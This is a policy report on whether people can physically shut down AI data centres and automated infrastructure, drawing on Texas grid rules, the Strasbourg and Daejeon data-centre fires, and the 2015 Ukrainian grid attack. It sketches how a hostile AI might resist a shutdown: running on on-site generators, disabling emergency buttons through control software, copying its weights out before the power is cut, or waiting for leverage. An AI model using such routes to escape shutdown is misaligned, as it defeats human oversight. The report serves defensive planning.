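The commission sided with ERCOT in late July 2026. It reasoned that if only the first data centre switched off, the second would use all the wind farm's output, leaving none for the grid. The second data centre must therefore disconnect fully within 30 minutes when ERCOT tells it to in an emergency. Utility Dive adds that this means opening a physical breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", so it may give less. The operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. The duty passes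 to any future owner, and the commission will review it after three to five years.

Crusoe warned that shutting down in 30 minutes could cause hardware failures across whole server clusters and destroy the results of unfinished computations. The commission answered that the grid's needs come before one data centre's hardware, and that the developer had voluntarily accepted the risk in return for a faster connection. This settles who bears the damage but not how large it would be. If ERCOT gives its hour of notice, at least the data loss should be modest, since developers routinely save the state of long training runs so that they can resume them.

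The order matters for the shutdown test because owners of AI data centres will probably raise the same objection to any emergency stop. Here a regulator heard the objection and ordered the stop anyway. But the commission's answer depends on a bargain, so a government could not use it against a data centre that had connected years earlier without making one.

Amazon and Vistra's proposal to put a campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, southwest of Fort Worth, may be a harder case. The application from Amazon and Vistra, a power company, was still pending when the commission decided on Goodnight. White & Case expect the nuclear cases to show whether the commission will apply the same conditions to every kind of power plant.

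Meanwhile, few new sites can come under the rules. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect, and ERCOT paused approvals to switch on data centres of 75 MW or more. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause. In September Abbott also ordered a halt on state environmental permits, which had ended by mid-November.

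### Why leaving the grid is not stopping

The Goodnight order requires the data centre to disconnect from the grid but not to shut down its computers. ERCOT needs the electricity, and it recovers the same amount whether the site shuts down or runs on its own generators.

Besides the wind farm, Crusoe's wider site includes 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction, nearly 1.8 times the demand of the two data centres in the commission's orders. The turbines are for a separate part of the project, and White & Case do not suggest that they would supply those data centres when ERCOT disconnects them. But computers that run on the turbines from the start would have no grid connection for ERCOT to cut.

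An illustrative campus makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that it uses 400 MW and normally buys all of it from the grid. It also has three supplies of its own, each able to carry the whole campus. All the figures here are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a large site:

- batteries that last 5 minutes at full load
- 134 diesel generators of 3 MW each, with fuel on site for 48 hours
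- gas turbines fed by a pipeline, with no gas stored on site.

A real campus might have only one or two of these, or enough of them for only part of its demand.

A stored supply lasts as long as its energy divided by the power the campus draws. At 400 MW, five minutes of battery power requires about 33 megawatt-hours (MWh), and 48 hours of diesel power requires 19,200 MWh. An operator, or an AI in control of the site, could make both last longer by running fewer computers.

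| Supply | Running time at 400 MW | Running time at 40 MW | What people would have to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Until the utility disconnects the site | The same | The utility's breaker |
| Batteries | 5 minutes | 50 minutes | Battery breakers |
| Diesel | 2 days | 20 days | Fuel valves or breakers on up to 134 generators |
| Pipeline gas | As long as gas arrives and the turbines work | The same | The gas valve, or the turbines' breakers |

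When the utility opens its breaker, the batteries take over immediately while the generators start. With an hour's notice, the operator could have the turbines running before the utility disconnects the site, and the computers would keep running without interruption. To stop them, a crew would have to disable all three supplies. If the crew closed the gas valve first, the diesel generators would start automatically, so it would do better to disable the diesel generators, then shut off the gas, then open the battery breakers.

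This takes time as well as knowledge. A crew that needed two minutes for each diesel generator would take about four and a half hours to shut down all 134, though ten crews could finish in under half an hour. A single emergency button for all the generators would be much faster. But if the button worked through the campus's control software, an AI that controlled the software might be able to disable it. Disconnecting the power inside the building would cut off every supply at once, if somebody knew where to do it and could do it safely.

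People outside the campus could still interrupt its fuel supply. At full load the diesel generators would burn about 108,000 litres an hour, assuming 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. Keeping them running beyond the second day would require a 30,000-litre tanker every 17 minutes, and the police could stop the tankers. At 40 MW, however, one tanker every three hours would nearly be enough, and the first would not be needed for 20 days. Pipeline gas lasts longest but is the simplest to cut off, because closing one valve upstream of the campus could stop every turbine. SB 6 does not cover that valve, and closing it might also cut off other customers on the same line.

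People can still cut the power to a data centre with on-site generation, meaning a power plant on the customer's side of the grid meter. But the switch is in a different place, a different company may own it, and no utility engineer has practised using it.

### How many data centres bring their own power?

The published totals for Texas do not separate out data centres that will have their own power plants. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, from the advocacy group Life:Powered, quotes the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's estimate that data centres using roughly 3,400 MW operate in the state, with another 4,700 MW under construction and nearly 29,000 MW planned. The turbines at Crusoe's site alone equal more than a quarter of the capacity now operating, which shows that such projects can be very large but not that they are common. Abbott's audit covers how every project in the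 queue will get its electricity, so ERCOT should soon be able to count the projects with their own plants. The count would miss fully off-grid projects, because they have no reason to join the queue.

The incentives favour data centres that can run without the grid. Chris Talley, co-founder of the firm GridTracker, wrote after the Goodnight decision that a data centre beside a power plant "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He told Utility Dive that he meant enough to run without the grid for a meaningful time, and he called this an untested assumption. White & Case suggest that 30-minute shutdowns could encourage long-duration energy storage and sites that never connect to the grid.

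Mondaq's *Texas Demonstrates Expanded Risks For Data Center Developers* (2026) notes that facilities with no grid connection may fall outside the pause, which also gives developers in a hurry a reason to build them. Abbott also wants lawmakers to encourage data centres to bring generating capacity that offsets their demand, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). That is sensible if the problem is a shortage of electricity, but it would also encourage data centres to become independent of the grid, making it harder to stop a dangerous AI by disconnecting them.

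Six regional grid operators elsewhere in the United States face the same choice, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares their new proposals. The proposals differ on how often operators may cut large customers' supply and on whether a new project must bring its own power. Rules that require new data centres both to accept cuts and to bring their own power would let people disconnect them from the grid, but would also ensure that the computers could run without grid power.

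### A switch for shortages

Suppose that engineers find an AI at a Texas campus copying itself to other sites on a day when the grid has electricity to spare. The utility could disconnect the campus within minutes, but SB 6 would not entitle it to do so, because the act's emergency powers apply only when the grid is in trouble. ERCOT would not raise the alarm either, because its operators monitor supply, demand and frequency and cannot see what the computers are doing. Of the six parts of shutdown authority, Texas has therefore built a physical means of stopping the grid supply, but it has not provided a way to notice a dangerous AI or a legal right to decide to shut it down. A law on shutdown orders, such as the bills before British and American legislators, could give a government that right.

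The equipment does well on independence because the utility operates it from outside the campus. An AI that controlled everything on the campus would still not control the utility's breaker. Remote operation weakens this independence somewhat, because the signal to open the breaker passes through the utility's computers. An AI might break into them, or the utility might one day use AI to run them. Staff who can go to the substation and open the breaker by hand would then be a valuable backup.

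Thirty minutes, though quick for a grid operator, is slow for containing software. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the campus could send out 10 gigabits a second, a complete copy could leave in about 13 minutes. Giving an hour's notice as well would protect the hardware but would also give the AI, or anyone helping it, more time. People would need to cut the network before the power, as in Colgan and colleagues' ladder of responses, but SB 6 contains nothing about networks.

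The act's requirement to install shutoff equipment is also limited to customers who connected after 2025. Utilities can physically disconnect older sites, including data centres that were already running AI when the act passed, but the act does not require those sites to prepare for disconnection.

Even the power to disconnect data centres first during a shortage is unusual. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest and the East Coast, wanted large new users to arrange extra power or face disconnection before other customers. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that federal regulators rejected that part of the plan in October 2026 because they thought PJM should not tell states and local utilities whom to cut off. David Rosner, one of the regulators, agreed that data centres without critical functions should be disconnected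 before ordinary customers, but he said that the states must write the rule. Officials are taking a long time to settle who may disconnect a data centre to keep hospitals running, so they should not expect to improvise an answer during an AI emergency.

### Energy systems as levers for AI safety

A 2026 proposal would close some of these gaps by deliberately using the electricity system for AI safety. It starts from the premise that a model can move between countries in minutes, while a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, cooling and several permits. Officials could attach conditions to those permits while the site is still being planned.

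A first step might be to require developers who apply for a connection to disclose who will own the site, whether it will train or run the most advanced models, what backup power it has and how it would shut down. Independent auditors would check the answers. Grid engineers could rely on a certificate from a body that understands AI instead of judging for themselves whether a model is dangerous, much as utilities already wait for an electrical inspector before they connect a new building. Sites that complied could get faster connections or better terms.

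The proposal would create legal authority to cut power to particular AI facilities in an emergency, with defined triggers, standards of evidence, time limits and a review afterwards. It would also extend oversight to private power plants and backup generators, since operators could otherwise avoid the grid rules by leaving the grid.

Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, provides a precedent for much of this. It has a special tariff for computers that mine cryptocurrency, under which it can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak, at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. The utility therefore treats computers differently according to what they compute, as an AI rule would also have to do. SB 6 provides a smaller precedent in Texas. It already requires large new customers to tell their utility about their backup generators, and the utility to pass the information to ERCOT.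 Customers need not report generators that can export power to the grid or those that could power less than half of the site. The campus in the example above could therefore run a tenth of its computers for weeks on generators too small to report.

According to the proposal, the switch could help even if nobody used it. An AI that needed fuel, control of the breakers and the cooperation of technicians before it could act against people without risking shutdown might wait until it had them, which would give people more time to notice the danger. This is plausible for an AI that plans ahead, but it would not help against one that acted rashly. A patient AI could also use the extra time to make itself indispensable.

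The proposal acknowledges that energy rules would be weakest where dangerous AI was cheap, spread over many small sites, hidden or abroad. Companies could split their computing between sites, label AI work as ordinary cloud services or generate their own power. Cutting power abruptly might also take down hospital or telephone systems in the same building and destroy evidence of what the AI had done. Governments could abuse information collected under the rules for surveillance or censorship, and energy regulators may lack the expertise or legal authority for the job. The proposal therefore treats control of electricity as one layer of defence among several, not a substitute for controls on chips, models or laboratories.

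These concessions leave mostly intact the case for the cheaper half of the proposal, which is to find out how a campus would keep running after a disconnection. This would cost little and interrupt nobody. Texas could learn most of what it needs by asking developers, on a form they already fill in, how long each supply lasts at a tenth of full load, where its valves and breakers are, and who is allowed to operate them. The answers would not reveal an AI's intentions, but a crew sent to stop one would know what to turn off after the utility had opened its breaker.

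## Cutting the power inside a data centre: the fires at Strasbourg and Daejeon

A data centre belonging to the French hosting company OVH (now OVHcloud) caught fire in Strasbourg early on 10 March 2021. Firefighters needed to know which switches to open, and although everyone there wanted the power off, making the site electrically safe took about an hour and a half. When the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon caught fire in September 2025, staff managed to switch everything off, but the government needed 95 days to bring it all back. AI caused neither fire, but together they were an unplanned test of two parts of shutdown authority, namely whether people can stop a system fast enough and whether they can bear the disruption that follows.

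### Between the street and a server

Electricity reaches a server through several layers of equipment, some of which keep the server running when others fail. The *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), from BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents, describes the arrangement at Strasbourg. Two 20,000-volt lines from the grid backed each other up, and diesel generators could replace both. Lead batteries supplied power until the generators reached full power. An uninterruptible power supply connected the batteries to the servers. Its rectifier converted alternating current to direct current, which charged the batteries and fed an inverter that converted it back to clean alternating current for the servers.

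Most large data centres have a similar layout:

| Layer | What it does | What happens if people switch off only this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Grid feed | Brings high-voltage electricity to the site | Batteries take over and the generators start |
| Transformer | Lowers the voltage | The same, unless a second transformer takes over |
| Generators | Replace the grid during a power cut | Nothing, as long as the grid supply works |
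| Battery system | Supplies the servers until the generators are ready | The servers behind it stop, unless a bypass or a second system feeds them |
| Distribution boards | Divide the power between rooms and rows | One room or row stops, unless it has a second supply |
| Rack | Holds the servers and their power strips | One rack stops |

To make a data centre safe for firefighters, people have to cut the main supply, disable the generators and let the batteries run down. They can stop the computers just by opening every breaker between the battery systems and the servers, which works equally well at a campus with on-site generation.

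### Strasbourg: everyone wanted the power off

The fire began in two power rooms on the ground floor of a building called SBG2. BEA-RI reconstructed what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | The fire alarm sounds, and a guard finds thick smoke two minutes later |
| 00:58 | Somebody gives the order to cut the site's power |
| 01:13 | OVH staff cut SBG2's backup supplies |
| 01:28 | They do the same for the other three working buildings |
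| 01:50 | The electricity company cuts the site off from the grid |
| 02:14 | SBG2, now completely ablaze, still has current in it |
| About 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate |
| 03:28 | No current remains anywhere on the site |

Isolation therefore took 92 minutes or two and a half hours, depending on the end point used. The fire service's account makes it slightly longer: according to Donelan (2022), in *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, a summary of press coverage posted to a mailing list for network engineers, firefighters still reported current in the inverters at 03:28. Press accounts need checking against the official report, though, because DCD's *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters* puts the grid disconnection at 01:30, twenty minutes too early.

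The Strasbourg site had no master switch that people could easily reach during a fire. Before its crew arrived, the electricity company ruled out opening the substation that fed SBG2, because the substation belonged to OVH. When the crew arrived at 01:27, the fire had made it too dangerous to cut the power on site, so the company had to cut it remotely from a substation further up the line.

The backup equipment caused more delay. The generators' controls were designed only to keep electricity flowing, so the generators would start automatically even during a fire. OVH staff had to disable them before the grid supply went off. Nobody knew exactly how long the batteries would last after that, but the electricity company estimated about twenty minutes.

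Meanwhile the firefighters could not use large amounts of water. Their report, quoted in TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*, describes electric arcs more than a metre long around the door of the power room. Even a quicker cut-off might not have saved SBG2, which had wooden floors, no sprinklers and a design that let smoke reach every storey within 15 minutes.

People noticed the danger in two minutes, and nobody seems to have disputed the decision to stop, but they couldn't act quickly because they had no switch within reach. The generators and batteries obstructed the shutdown just by working as designed. At such a site, an AI with the goal of staying on could have gained a lot of time without doing anything.

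However, the 92 minutes are a poor estimate of how long it would take to stop an AI. Firefighters needed every cable to be dead, and many of the servers may have stopped long before that. A crew sent to stop an AI would also not normally have to deal with burning switches. But the shutdown could take longer if the AI resisted or the owner objected.

All this backup could keep the site live when everybody wanted it off, but it did not guarantee power at other times. Carnino and Marquet (2019) describe an outage there in November 2017, when OVH's chief executive reported that both grid connections were down and both sets of generators had failed.

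### Why operators guard the button

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, often red and near the exit. Pressing it trips the breakers that feed the room, including the battery system's output breakers, and normally also stops the cooling fans. The button usually has its own wiring, so it should work even if somebody has taken over the building's control software. But it typically cuts power to only one room, so an AI with a copy in the next room would keep running.

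A visitor who mistakes the emergency power-off button for a door release stops every server in the room, interrupting whatever each was writing to disk. Staff then have to look for damaged data and failed parts, and restart the machines in the right order. Operators therefore put the button under a hinged cover or add a key or an alarm, and many would prefer not to have the button at all.

The US National Electrical Code is a model code that states and cities adopt in different editions. Its Article 645 lets owners of computer rooms use more relaxed wiring methods, such as running cables under a raised floor. In return, they must provide a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a marked zone of it, along with the dedicated cooling. Staff and firefighters must be able to reach the controls in a fire, and the disconnection must separate the batteries from the equipment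 they supply. Owners who follow the code's ordinary wiring rules instead do not need these controls.

There is also an exemption for "critical operations data systems", which have to run continuously for reasons such as public safety, national security or business continuity. Their owners may leave out the remote controls if they have an approved shutdown procedure, smoke detection, suitable fire suppression and qualified people always available to advise firefighters. The exemption is very broad, since almost any commercial data centre can claim business continuity.

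Replacing a button with a procedure is reasonable if people know the procedure and have practised it. At night, OVH had one guard and two technicians at Strasbourg and needed on-call staff to help with the electrical work. BEA-RI recommended emergency procedures for isolating the site, with exercises to test them. It also wanted data centres to be able to disconnect from the grid without waiting for an outside company.

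In its official reply, OVH (2022) pointed out that cutting a data centre's power affects thousands of customers. It had written procedures for cutting the power quickly and rewritten its electrical documents so that firefighters could understand them. It was also installing remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that staff could shut down the affected part of a site and leave other customers running. Zones would also help in an AI emergency, because people will act sooner if they can stop one hall without stopping ten. But they would need some way other than smoke detectors to find out which hall the AI was in.

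### Daejeon: a stop that took 95 days to undo

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computers for hundreds of government services. At about 20:15 on 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in its Daejeon centre as workers were moving batteries to the basement, away from the servers. Staff cut the power to the burning room at 23:02, and shut down every system in the centre between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a reform plan by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), gives this official chronology.

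Officials first counted 647 halted systems. The fire directly destroyed 96 of them, and staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from heat, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. Staff therefore deliberately stopped about 85% of the systems in the first count. In Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems*, a vice minister explained that the cooling had failed and the servers might quickly overheat. The public directly used 436 of the 647 systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *"436 Public Services Halted"… NIRS Fire Extinguished After 22 Hours*.

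For nearly two weeks, the government did not know exactly what it had switched off. Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reports that officials corrected their first count of affected systems on 9 October, after they had restored the centre's own management system.

By that date, staff had restored 27.2% of the 709 systems, or about 193. Even if all 193 were among those that staff had deliberately shut down, more than 350 of that group were still off. That figure assumes the early split between burnt and switched-off systems was roughly right, which is uncertain because staff also had to clean dust off equipment in rooms next to the fire. The 40 most important systems were not all back until 31 October, five weeks after the fire, and the last of the 709 returned on 30 December.

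Switching the systems off had taken three and a half hours. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* describes how people had trouble with the post, mobile identity cards and the website for booking cremations just before the Chuseok holiday. Companies could not use the state procurement system. Civil servants permanently lost their shared drive, which held 858 terabytes. It had no backup because it was too big to copy, an official explained in BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*.

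A clean shutdown would not cause some of these losses. The fire destroyed the shared drive, and staff had to repair the cooling and the network before restarting anything. A planned stop in an undamaged building would be much easier to undo. Still, Daejeon gives a fair idea of what a government would have to fear before ordering one.

The officials at Daejeon also had an easier decision than they would have had with an AI they only suspected was dangerous. They could not have kept the services running for long, because the servers would have failed without cooling. If engineers had suspected that an AI on those servers was dangerous, ministers would have had to weigh the certain loss of hundreds of services against a danger that might not exist. They could easily have asked for more evidence and delayed the shutdown until after the holiday.

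### Paying for a stop that people can bear

South Korea is now spending money to make the next shutdown less disruptive. The National AI Strategy Committee proposes recovery targets of up to one hour for the most critical systems, 3 to 12 hours for essential public services and up to five days for important office systems. These targets amount to an official estimate of how long the country can do without each service.

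The short targets are expensive to meet. For 2026 the plan allots 212 billion won to 13 systems that will run at two sites at once, so that the service continues if either site fails. Another 121 systems will get only a continuously updated copy of their data, for 94 billion won in total. Running a system at two sites costs about 16 billion won, roughly twenty times as much as keeping a copy of its data.

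Officials can switch off a data centre with much less hesitation if the tax records it holds are also available from a data centre in another city. But if an AI also runs in both places, they have to shut it down in both. A government that wants to be able to stop an AI should therefore duplicate the services people need and make sure that at least one copy can run without the AI.

It should also test the arrangement. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company, told the committee that it cuts all power to its headquarters without warning to see whether its backup centre takes over. The company said these drills depend on the determination of the person in charge because they interrupt service. The plan requires agencies with recovery systems to run realistic drills at least once a year. An agency head who has been through a planned outage will probably find it easier to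 order a shutdown in an emergency.

### The false-alarm objection

Daejeon is also an argument against the shutdown test. The centre would have failed badly because shutting it down was so disruptive, yet it held government computers and nobody was using them to prepare a takeover. Hospital records and the electricity grid would fail for the same reason, since people die if they stop for long. A test that hospitals fail along with dangerous AI sites seems to measure usefulness, which is no evidence of a hostile purpose.

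Defenders of the test can accept all of this, because the test measures exposure, not guilt. Exposure is how badly off people would be if a facility had to stop or came under hostile control. The missing switch at Strasbourg was a problem whether or not OVH was at fault. BEA-RI likewise established that people could not isolate the site quickly and made recommendations, but left questions of fault to the courts.

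The reply does limit what governments may do with the result. A failed test cannot justify seizing a site or accusing its owner. Because so many vital services would fail the test, inspectors would also need to ask whether an AI controls the service or shares its computers. A hospital's records system is exposed to fires and hackers even without an AI, but if an AI runs it, the patients' dependence on the system also protects the AI from being switched off, whatever its goals are.

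The remedy also has to suit the service. An emergency shutdown button for a hospital's records would endanger patients, because anyone could press it by mistake or out of malice. The hospital needs a way to remove the AI while doctors can still read the records, perhaps on a second system or on paper. It also needs staff who still know how to work without the AI.

A harder problem is that owners will seek exemptions on the grounds that their services are too important. The American electrical code already allows such exemptions from the emergency button, provided the owner has trained people and an approved procedure. A shutdown test could similarly let the owner of a vital service do without a quick stop, provided the owner proves in a regular drill that the public can get through a slow one.

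## Running a power grid by hand: the attack on Ukraine in 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies, Prykarpattyaoblenergo, Kyivoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo, and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored it by hand, in most places within six hours. The hackers were human, but a company that wanted to switch off a dangerous AI without causing a blackout would likewise have to disconnect a control system it could no longer trust and keep the grid running without it.

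### Operators who could only watch

A distribution company takes electricity from the national grid and delivers it to homes and businesses through substations. Each substation has circuit breakers, large switches that cut power to customers when they open. At the three companies, dispatchers in a control room could open and close many of these breakers from their screens. This remote control may have made the companies attractive targets, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the cybersecurity training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information.

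The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for months and had stolen staff passwords. On the day of the attack, they mostly used the companies' own software. According to Booz Allen's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), they clicked through the operators' screens and opened the breakers one by one. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, draws on American officials' interviews with the staff. It reports that the dispatchers' keyboards and mice stopped working, but their screens still showed what the hackers were doing. The dispatchers had noticed the danger and had full authority to stop it, but to do so they needed the computers they no longer controlled.

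The hackers then tried to slow the recovery. They changed passwords, wiped computers and ruined the devices that carried commands from the control room to the breakers, so the companies had to replace those devices. They also switched off backup power through its remote controls. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that one control centre lost its backup supply at 6 p.m., after which its operators couldn't even monitor the grid. In a 2021 update to ICS-CERT's public alert, the American government blamed Russian state hackers for the attack.

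Kyivoblenergo told its customers that it had lost 30 substations, that 80,000 customers had lost power, and that everyone had it back by 18:56, about three and a half hours after the intrusion began. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* gives a restoration time of three to six hours for all the companies. The total number of substations lost is less certain. SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 but suspected the true number was higher, which it must be if Kyivoblenergo alone lost 30. ICS-CERT's figure of more than 50 is more believable.

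More than two months after the power came back on, staff were still working the substations by hand because they could not operate the breakers remotely, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

The companies might have caught the hackers much earlier. Idaho National Laboratory lists 48 signs that the hackers' methods could have produced before the blackout, and thinks staff had a good chance of spotting 34 of them. ICS-CERT found that in one case the hackers created accounts for themselves weeks ahead, and nobody was watching for that. ICS-CERT interviewed staff at six organisations, only one of which monitored its control network as ICS-CERT recommends. That organisation had no outage, but two others that did not follow the advice also avoided one.

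### Why the crews succeeded

According to SANS, field staff switched each substation from automatic to manual mode and then closed the breakers. The order mattered because at a typical substation, a breaker in manual mode ignores commands from the control room. If the crews had closed the breakers first, the hackers could have opened them again.

The trade publication E&E News reports that the substations still had hand controls from Soviet times. Suzanne Spaulding, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". The companies had no plan for their control system being used against them, but ICS-CERT thinks they recovered quickly because their staff had experience operating the grid manually. The staff had this experience partly because equipment often failed, so they routinely sent trucks to substations.

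The crews could drive their trucks without a control system, but they needed to know where to go. The hackers came closer to preventing that when they attacked one company's internal telephone server and cut its control room off from its regional offices and substations. ICS-CERT does not explain how the company then reached its crews. It must have had another channel, such as mobile phones or radios, or its crews must have been able to work out for themselves what to do. The American National Academies list emergency communication equipment among the things repair crews need after damage to a grid.

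The Ukrainians were also lucky. The hackers left the breakers themselves intact. The day was unusually mild for December, and Sobczak and Behr note that hospitals in the region routinely kept backup generators because people were used to power cuts. Most people could therefore bear six hours without electricity.

They were also running the easier part of a grid. A closed breaker stays closed, so a distribution network mostly keeps working when nobody is controlling it. SANS says it has seen many companies lose their control computers without any customer losing power. Power stations are different, because supply has to match demand from second to second, and automatic controls do most of the balancing. In Ukraine those controls were still running. The attack is good evidence that trained staff can run regional distribution networks by hand for months, but not that anyone could run a whole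 national grid that way.

### How automation wears the ability away

A more automated power company would still have trucks and many breakers that technicians could operate by hand, but it would be more likely to lack technicians to send, or to have technicians who had never done the job. ICS-CERT warned in 2016 that American infrastructure relied more on automation than Ukraine's did. Robert M. Lee, one of the investigators, thinks the American grid would be harder to take down than Ukraine's but might be easier to keep down.

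Remote control reduces the number of people a company needs at its substations, which is one of the main reasons to buy it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 50 substations and a crew needs 45 minutes to restore each one, including the drive. Seven crews could restore them all within six hours, while two would need almost 19. Keeping the substations in manual mode can take many more people than switching them to it. Posting one person at each substation day and night would take 210 people working 40 hours a week. Marty Edwards, who ran ICS-CERT, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company in one small region than for one spread over several states.

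The people who remain also get less practice. The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, about the people who supervise automated factories and power plants. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to deal with whatever goes wrong. The operator has little to do on most days, so her skills fade. But she has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which is when she needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge adds that the earliest automated plants relied on the skills of staff who used to run them by hand, and that later generations of operators will not have those skills.

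A company can therefore automate its control room and pass every test for ten years because the people who ran it before automation still work there. The loss of their skills becomes apparent only when they retire. Tom Fanning, then head of the American power company Southern, unintentionally made the same point when he said the industry could be run manually because "We used to do it."

Monitoring an automated system does not replace this practice. Bainbridge cited research that found even motivated people cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display where hardly anything happens. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the fewest chances to learn on the job. That spending is hard to justify to a finance director who bought the system partly to save on staff.

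Some equipment also can't be run by hand. A technician can disconnect the inverter that links a solar farm or a large battery to the grid, but she can't do its job, because it switches current on and off thousands of times a second. Operators could still shut down a grid that depended heavily on such equipment, but they couldn't run it by hand, so each shutdown would be more disruptive. Breakers have a milder version of this problem. Technicians may be able to close one by hand, but the relay that opens it again during a fault is now often a small computer. If hackers or an AI had tampered with the relay, the crew would be closing the breaker without knowing whether it would protect them.

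Speed matters too, because dispatchers can plan repairs over hours but can't check decisions that a computer makes every second. Bainbridge thought it was impossible for a person to supervise such decisions, since engineers use the computer because it takes in more information and acts faster than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The hackers worked at human speed in 2015, but for a second attack on Ukraine's grid in 2016 they had software that could send commands directly in the technical languages that substation equipment uses. An AI controller would already have that access in normal operation.

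Companies often put the controls on the same network as the system they may need to stop. In Ukraine the hackers reached the breakers and the backup power through remote connections that the companies had installed for convenience. ICS-CERT recommends that companies let readings leave the control system through a "data diode", a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Staff outside the control system could then see what was happening, but nobody could send commands back in. SANS and E-ISAC also suggest limiting each workstation to part of the network, so that whoever takes over the workstation for the eastern breakers cannot operate the western ones. A company could limit an AI in the same way, but the AI would be less useful, because much of the gain from optimising a grid comes from controlling all of it at once.

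Recent evidence of how far this erosion has gone among grid operators since 2015 is mostly the judgement of experienced people. In Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, Phil Tonkin, who managed protection and control equipment at the British company National Grid at the time of the attack, writes that companies now watch their control networks much more closely. But he says the basic design of power systems has not changed, and operators still need to control the grid remotely from dispatch centres. Dragos sells security monitoring, so it has an interest in both claims. Neither claim shows how many crews could still run a grid by hand as the Ukrainians did.

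Chemical plants may be a better place to find out whether operators lose their skill at manual control. After the 35-day trial at JSR, Yokogawa's AI also went into use at ENEOS Materials. A plant like that could time its operators running the unit by hand before it installed the AI, then repeat the exercise every year. If the times grew longer, the increase would directly measure the operators' loss of skill.

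### Proving that people can take over

A 2026 proposal, which includes a 72-hour test described on the Effective Altruism Forum, would make operators demonstrate this ability before they let AI run a system. The details concern chemical plants, but most would also suit a grid company.

The plant would decide in advance what should make people take over, such as faulty sensor data, pressure or temperature close to the limit at which the emergency system shuts the unit down, or an operator's feeling that something is wrong. When any of these occurs, the operators switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice. The person at the console may do this without asking the AI team, and the shift supervisor then decides how long the AI stays off. Security staff investigate but can't veto an urgent safety decision. Many emergency plans allow people to override the machine but don't specify who may do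 it, and these rules fill that gap.

The drill starts when staff switch off the AI. They lose its recommendations, alarm sorting and forecasts, but keep the ordinary instruments and the independent emergency systems. The proposal gives stabilising the unit within 30 minutes as an example of a pass mark. Staff would then have to keep it within agreed margins of error for up to 72 hours. The company would also record how many mistakes people made without the AI and what share of the staff had ever taken part in such a drill.

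The exercise includes switching the AI back on. Engineers first have to find out what went wrong. When the AI is back on, it only makes recommendations, and staff compare these with their own decisions while they continue to run the unit. Managers check whether the staff can still correctly disagree with the AI.

The proposal leaves open how often to hold the drills and what margin of error is acceptable. Staff turnover is a rough guide to how often they are needed. If a fifth of the operators leave each year, then three years after a drill about half of the current operators will never have done one. An annual drill would keep that share at about a fifth. The margin of error has to depend on the service. A grid company could reasonably pass if it supplied hospitals and water pumps without interruption while other customers took turns losing power.

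An AI that was waiting for a better time to resist could let a test of its off switch succeed, but it could not as easily make people good at running a plant without its help. It could still influence the result if it helped choose the date or the crew, so the company should pick both by lot and use whoever is on shift. Legislators have begun to take up parts of this idea. Montana has created a duty to return infrastructure to human control, and a proposed British amendment includes emergency exercises.

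### The case for leaving it automated

Automation also prevents blackouts, far more often than hackers cause them. Without it, when a power line fails, a crew has to drive along the line, which may be 20 miles long, to find the damage and then open switches by hand on both sides of it. The company can then reconnect everybody else, who may have been without power for an hour or more (Inside Energy, 2015). Automatic switches can isolate the damaged section much sooner.

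As a rough calculation, if all 225,000 affected customers in Ukraine had been without power for the full six hours, they would have lost 1.35 million customer-hours. Automatic switching that spared each of them one hour of outage a year would make up for that in six years. If such attacks happen less than once every six years, the automation is worth having even though it let the hackers in.

But the calculation assumes that crews can still restore power in six hours. If nobody could work the substations and the blackout lasted six days, it would take 144 years of those savings to make up for it. The harm would also grow faster than the length of the blackout, since hospital generators run out of fuel and water pumps stop. So the argument supports buying automatic switches but not getting rid of the crews and hand controls afterwards, and a company can have both if somebody pays for them.

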